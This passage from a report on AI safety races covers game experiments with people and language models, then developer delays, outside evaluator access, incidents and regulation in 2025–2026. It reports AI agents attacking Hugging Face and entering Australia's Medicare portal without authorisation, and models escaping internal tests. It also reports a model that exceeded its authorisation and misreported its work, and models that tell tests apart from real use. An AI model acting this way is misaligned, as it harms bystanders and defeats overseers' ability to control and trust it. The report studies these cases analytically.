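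Only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality. It also had no users or scrutiny, so it does not test remedies that work through customers or regulators. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The participants were volunteers playing for a £2 prize and, unlike developers, had no shareholders, lawyers or reputation to consider.

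### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same race, each against a copy of itself. They compared 420 individual records of play from the models, 60 for each, with 340 from the human experiment.

In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for people and for the five models with detailed figures.

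| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of unsafe choices, 33 percent, suggests that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent risk. If so, it switched between 10 and 60 percent risk, the range in which mutual safety becomes worthwhile, whereas people made no such switch.

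GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it did little to predict what GPT-5-nano did.

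A one-sentence instruction could affect a model's choices more than any payoff. Pham and colleagues sometimes told a model how much its company's executive liked taking risks. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A researcher could therefore make a simulated industry of developers look careful or reckless by changing that one sentence.

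Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Most of the race models predict that extra competitors make safety harder to achieve, but neither language model became steadily less safe as the group grew. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because each combination of language model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the round payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

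Language models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues tested this with an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. The test shows that a model can make plausible moves, and even recite the rules, without keeping track of the game, though the seven newer models may well do better.

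### Language models as regulators, users and commentators

In two experiments from 2025, language models played the roles in the regulation and media games. Both experiments used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which developers have since replaced with far more capable models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a user, a developer and a regulator, with payoffs taken from Alalawi and colleagues. In single-round games with GPT-4o, conditional trust made users more willing to adopt the product, developers safer and regulators more effective. It had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, where users refused the product, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax.

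When regulation costs little, both outcomes are equilibria of this game, so the two models may have settled on different ones without either necessarily making a mistake. In games of ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have learned public distrust of regulators from their training data. They compare choosing a language model to choosing a population of human participants.

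In their 2025 preprint, Balabanova and colleagues added a fourth copy to play the commentator. Each copy made one choice, without communicating with the others. When commentators could investigate developers, the developers were mostly safe and the regulators were always lax, as the theory predicts. When commentators could investigate regulators instead, developers were unsafe more often. Most regulators were still lax, which the theory does not predict. Commentators usually investigated when accurate reports earned them enough reputation.

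These results show how the two models responded to a written list of sixteen possible outcomes and their payoffs. The game had only one round, so no player could build a reputation or copy a more successful player, although both processes are central to the theory.

### Cooperation that does not depend on the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models respond to incentives. Its game includes a shared catastrophe, which the race does not. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

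If all six pay their fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better by paying when p is above one half and by keeping its money when p is below that.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. Judged by the high-risk games alone, these models would have seemed to be investing sensibly against a catastrophe.

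Several models correctly identified which choice paid better at each level of risk, yet hardly changed what they contributed. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners who never paid, which put the target out of reach. The best response was to pay nothing, but no model did so consistently. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most payments at zero risk. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk.

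Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if players copied those who earned more. Within a group of six, whoever pays least earns most, because all six share the same pool. Copying within one group therefore favoured the model that contributed least and made groups less successful. In a population of 30 players who met in random groups, copying favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. An industry with a handful of leading developers is more like the single group, so copying the most profitable rival could be particularly harmful to its safety.

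Simulated players can help researchers prepare an experiment by revealing unclear instructions or predictions that depend on the wording. Their choices are also evidence about how AI agents behave, which matters if firms let such agents make decisions about safety. But they cannot show how firms would behave, because the share of unsafe choices in the same race ranged from 17 to 83 percent, and none of these experiments compared a language model's choices with those of a real developer.

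### How to test scrutiny directly

Economists have studied inspections in experiments with paid volunteers. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) let an authority pay to check whether someone had met a standard, and found that fines deterred violations. Theory predicts that result for their game, but in the reward model of Alalawi and colleagues, a larger penalty mainly leads regulators to enforce less. An experiment on AI safety would therefore need regulators who can choose how much to enforce.

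Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, compared random audits of firms with audits aimed at those that seemed to under-report most. They also varied how much participants could observe about one another's identity, output and compliance. Experimenters could add similar variations to the basic game between developers and users, with the payoffs from the first table and enough rounds for developers to learn what sells.

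| Scrutiny | What the models predict |
|---|---|
| None | Unsafe development, and users refuse |
| Free reports that are 90% accurate | Safety pays once 31% of users follow them |
| Free reports that are 60% accurate | Safety never pays, even if all users follow them |
| Reports that are 90% accurate and cost 0.05 | Users stop buying reports as products become safer, and unsafe development returns |
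| A regulator who must pay to enforce and gains nothing from it | The regulator cuts corners, and so do developers |

It would be especially informative to compare a group given free reports that are 90 percent accurate with a group given free reports that are 60 percent accurate. The payoffs from safe and unsafe products would be the same in both groups, so any difference in developers' behaviour would be due to the accuracy of the reports. If developers were equally safe in both groups, their behaviour would depend more on habit or conscience than on the incentive in the theoretical models.

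Another group could include bystanders, participants who make no choices but lose money when someone adopts an unsafe product. This would show whether informed users refuse a product that harms only other people. To measure how developers react to rivals, researchers could pair some developers with a computer that moves at random. This would separate the effect of a rival's move from the effect of the players' shared history.

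Researchers should recruit all the groups at the same time, assign people to them at random and register the main comparisons in advance. Recruiting managers who make decisions about product safety would make the experiment more like decision-making in real firms, though the stakes in the experiment would still be tiny compared with those an AI developer faces.

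## What developers and their outside examiners have done

The people and language models in these experiments had little to lose from a bad choice, whereas AI companies have billions of dollars at stake. In 2025 and 2026, several of these companies had to choose between a faster release and a safer one. Their record offers evidence on whether developers invest in safety under competitive pressure, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether they face consequences when they fall short on safety. Most of the cases involve a single company and have more than one plausible cause.

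### Paying for safety while rivals press

In late September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

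In the basic game, a purely selfish developer never pays for safety that users cannot see. OpenAI did give up a release, but perhaps for selfish reasons. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product, and Trout would expect competition for customers to correct such faults. The sacrifice was also modest, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

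The company accepted several other delays. In the summer of 2025 it twice postponed an open model, the second time to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall such a model once it is public, according to Samaa TV. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Seetharaman of Reuters. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

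That last delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, after concluding that the model did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The known delays add up to weeks. In Gan's model, a developer that takes a month longer when others do not loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, before counting the benefit of lower risk. These cases show that a leading developer will accept a loss of that size, but not what it would do if safety work delayed it by a year.

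Some precautions are harder to explain by customer demand. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of the people these safeguards protect do not pay for the product. Fear of liability or new laws could still have motivated the companies, as could their staff's convictions.

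OpenAI's two-week pause also comes close to the test of mutual restraint suggested earlier, in which one company slows down and its rivals can either do the same or continue. Anthropic shows no sign of having slowed down. By an outside estimate discussed below, its models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as they had before. But a yearly rate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down during those two weeks, and the company may not have known of the pause in time to respond.

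### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

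This policy resembles the conditionally safe strategy in Han and colleagues' race, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival. The policy can discourage a rival from cutting corners if the rival would suffer from the race that follows, but it does nothing to discourage a company that expects to be behind anyway. It also lets the least careful of the capable developers lower the standard for the rest, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

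The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with documentation that mentioned no safety tests before release, though the company may have run tests without publishing them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* warns that such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too. According to Transformer, V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, so it would be a poor excuse for invoking OpenAI's clause. American companies were also watching one another closely. The week V3.2 came out, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3.

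Safety spending figures would show the effect of competition more directly, but they are scarce and hard to check. OpenAI pledged at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety, four times the share Gan assumes for a developer in a race. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, said it had not kept the pledge. Sam Altman reaffirmed it in August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company had and which projects it counted as safety work. The two men may have counted differently, but rivals have little reason to match a pledge that nobody can audit.

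### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In 2025, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that American and British government institutes and the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. These testers saw early versions as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of its capacity for deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things.

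Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release may miss a dangerous ability. Such testing also comes too late when a model does harm during development, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate that attack, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time would have helped, as would better tools for following what large groups of agents do.

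In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

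| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
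| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

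According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. A middle tier of evaluators will have similar rights to publish but less access than METR. OpenAI's evaluators publish their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

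Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers the work valuable, but concludes that the terms do not fulfil Altman's September promise.

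Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

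The limits do protect proprietary information. Both companies feared that evaluators could carry it to a rival, and discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Such a ban would make mutual restraint harder, because someone who knew both companies would be well placed to assure each that the other was keeping to a safe pace. METR, as an organisation, now works with both.

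Even a well-informed evaluator needs a reason to report bad news. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. According to METR, it received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has no fees to lose, but it could lose access, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, users reward a strict regulator by adopting the products it oversees. In METR's case, the companies being examined control the reward, and they might not invite a strict evaluator. METR's published work so far shows little sign of timidity. In 2026 it spent three weeks testing each company's system for monitoring its own agents, and reported new vulnerabilities in both.

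### METR's findings on Anthropic

METR has also examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, so a company under pressure to race has a reason to understate the speedup. Anthropic discussed the speedup in a February 2026 risk report, and in May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

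In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It published two documents on November 5. In one, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the other, it found that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

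The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and it measured tasks where success is easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI explains four fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's statement in August could therefore have been accurate while its report as a whole made progress seem slower than it was.

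METR gave outsiders an account besides Anthropic's, but they cannot check either one. According to long extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms of the project let Anthropic redact anything. METR could state only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing evidence. In October, METR obtained terms for its embedded staff that are stricter on the company.

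Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious in a race, although in Gan's model developers slow down when they share all their capability findings at once. Secrecy serves both Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated safety concern, so nobody outside can tell how much each contributed to the decision.

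Within days, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress rather than to what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have forced the admission, but McCandlish had already promised an update on the policy, and a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason not to mislead investors. That legal motive would fit the finding of *Whose Risks Count?* that companies disclose what someone can hold them accountable for.

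Anthropic's own internal oversight had been less demanding. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This may not have mattered much here, since METR had access to the private version anyway.

The public has less information about most companies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on how well they had prepared for extreme risks from future AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. These grades predate the incidents and the evaluator agreements of 2026. They are also based largely on what companies make public, so a careful but secretive company could get a bad grade.

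### Incidents and who learned of them

Evaluator access is most useful before something goes wrong, and afterwards much depends on whether the developer tells those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. At the end of that month OpenAI apologised, promised reforms and offered to fund cyber defences in Australia.

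Medicare patients were bystanders, so the case supports the argument for a regulator that can demand prompt reports. For about three months, no official could investigate the breach and no journalist could report it, so every penalty in the models was effectively zero. These dates do not prove that OpenAI hid the breach, since it may have discovered late what its agent had done. In that case, a duty to report would help only if the company also had to monitor its agents better.

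Other disclosures came more readily. By August, Anthropic and Meta had each reported that models had escaped from internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's troubles may have made it less embarrassing for the two companies to admit their own, or they may have expected someone else to reveal the incidents if they did not.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though a fair comparison would have to account for how much each model was tested. The institute's figures are valuable because they do not depend on a company's decision to publish.

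A lawsuit may reveal more. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The difference does not prove that OpenAI concealed incidents, since the two sides may define an incident differently and no court has tested the state's allegations. If California wins, the case would show that general law can penalise a developer even where no specific AI rule applies.

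### Voluntary commitments and government orders

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such efforts remained voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI made a similar commitment in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. In December, Reuters reported that they had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

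The companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must measure. The Accord does not penalise a company that misses a deadline or ignores an auditor, so F in the regulator model is zero unless the public, investors or the government react in some other way. In Gan's model, audits reduce the danger only as far as they lead to more or better safety research.

The Accord may still have had an effect. OpenAI said its four evaluator agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, which suggests that even a promise without penalties can give a government some influence. But Altman had endorsed embedded evaluators on September 12, more than two weeks before the Accord, after Anthropic promised to admit them. Rivalry over reputation could explain the agreements just as well. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord but not the earlier, more generous promise.

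On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bad publicity had never taken a leading model off the market so quickly. Supporters of regulation can point to the case as proof that a state can impose a heavy burden on a developer without waiting for a new law.

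A loss of this kind gives developers a reason to build safely only if doing so lets them avoid it. In the regulator model, the penalty falls only on unsafe developers. If officials withdraw an AI model because it is powerful, or for reasons unrelated to its safeguards, the developer has no more reason to build safely than before. As of early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework it uses to test models. Developers may know more about the criteria than the public does, but customers and rivals cannot tell from a withdrawal what the developer did wrong.

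The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the penalties in the models. As adopted in 2024, it allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If the Commission caught one violation in four and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €300 million, which would deter only shortcuts that saved less than that. Delaying a major release could easily cost a developer more, so the Act's effect will depend heavily on how often the Commission finds violations and whether it can also keep a model off the European market.

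### When press coverage changed a developer's conduct

OpenAI changed its exit contracts in May 2024 after a Vox investigation, an example that supporters of media scrutiny can cite. Altman said the company had also given up the right to take back stock options it had already granted. Staff anger may have influenced the change as much as Vox's readers did. The change was also a small sacrifice for OpenAI, since it affected neither the company's products nor the speed of its research.

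In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached one level of risk, ASL-3, it would have defined the next, ASL-4, including the capabilities that would trigger it and tests for warning signs. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that day that the original commitment was gone. Anthropic stood by the change. It called the 2023 policy outdated, pointed to a revision from October 2024, and noted that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. That policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in 2023.

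This supports the sceptics, who doubt that publicity can make a developer keep a promise when breaking it doesn't affect customers. A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic had learned from two years of testing and thought the new policy was better. It had, after all, applied stronger protections to the model than to any before it. But rivals have little reason to trust a commitment that a developer can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient, even if each revision is sensible.

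Reuters reported in mid-October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish "without editorial control". Anthropic disputed that it had sought such control in all its discussions, and within days of the report it announced that it could not veto METR's findings. The story may not have prompted the announcement. According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8, before the story appeared. Anthropic may have expected the coverage, or the evaluators may have bargained well. METR published its conditions on October 14, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

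OpenAI's terms for its evaluators have drawn similar criticism since November, and by early December it had announced no changes to them. It has described the agreements as a first phase. If press coverage can influence these terms, the next round should give evaluators access to internal messages and to employees whom OpenAI has not selected. Those changes would be riskier for the company than rewriting an exit contract was, because they could expose decisions it would prefer to keep private.
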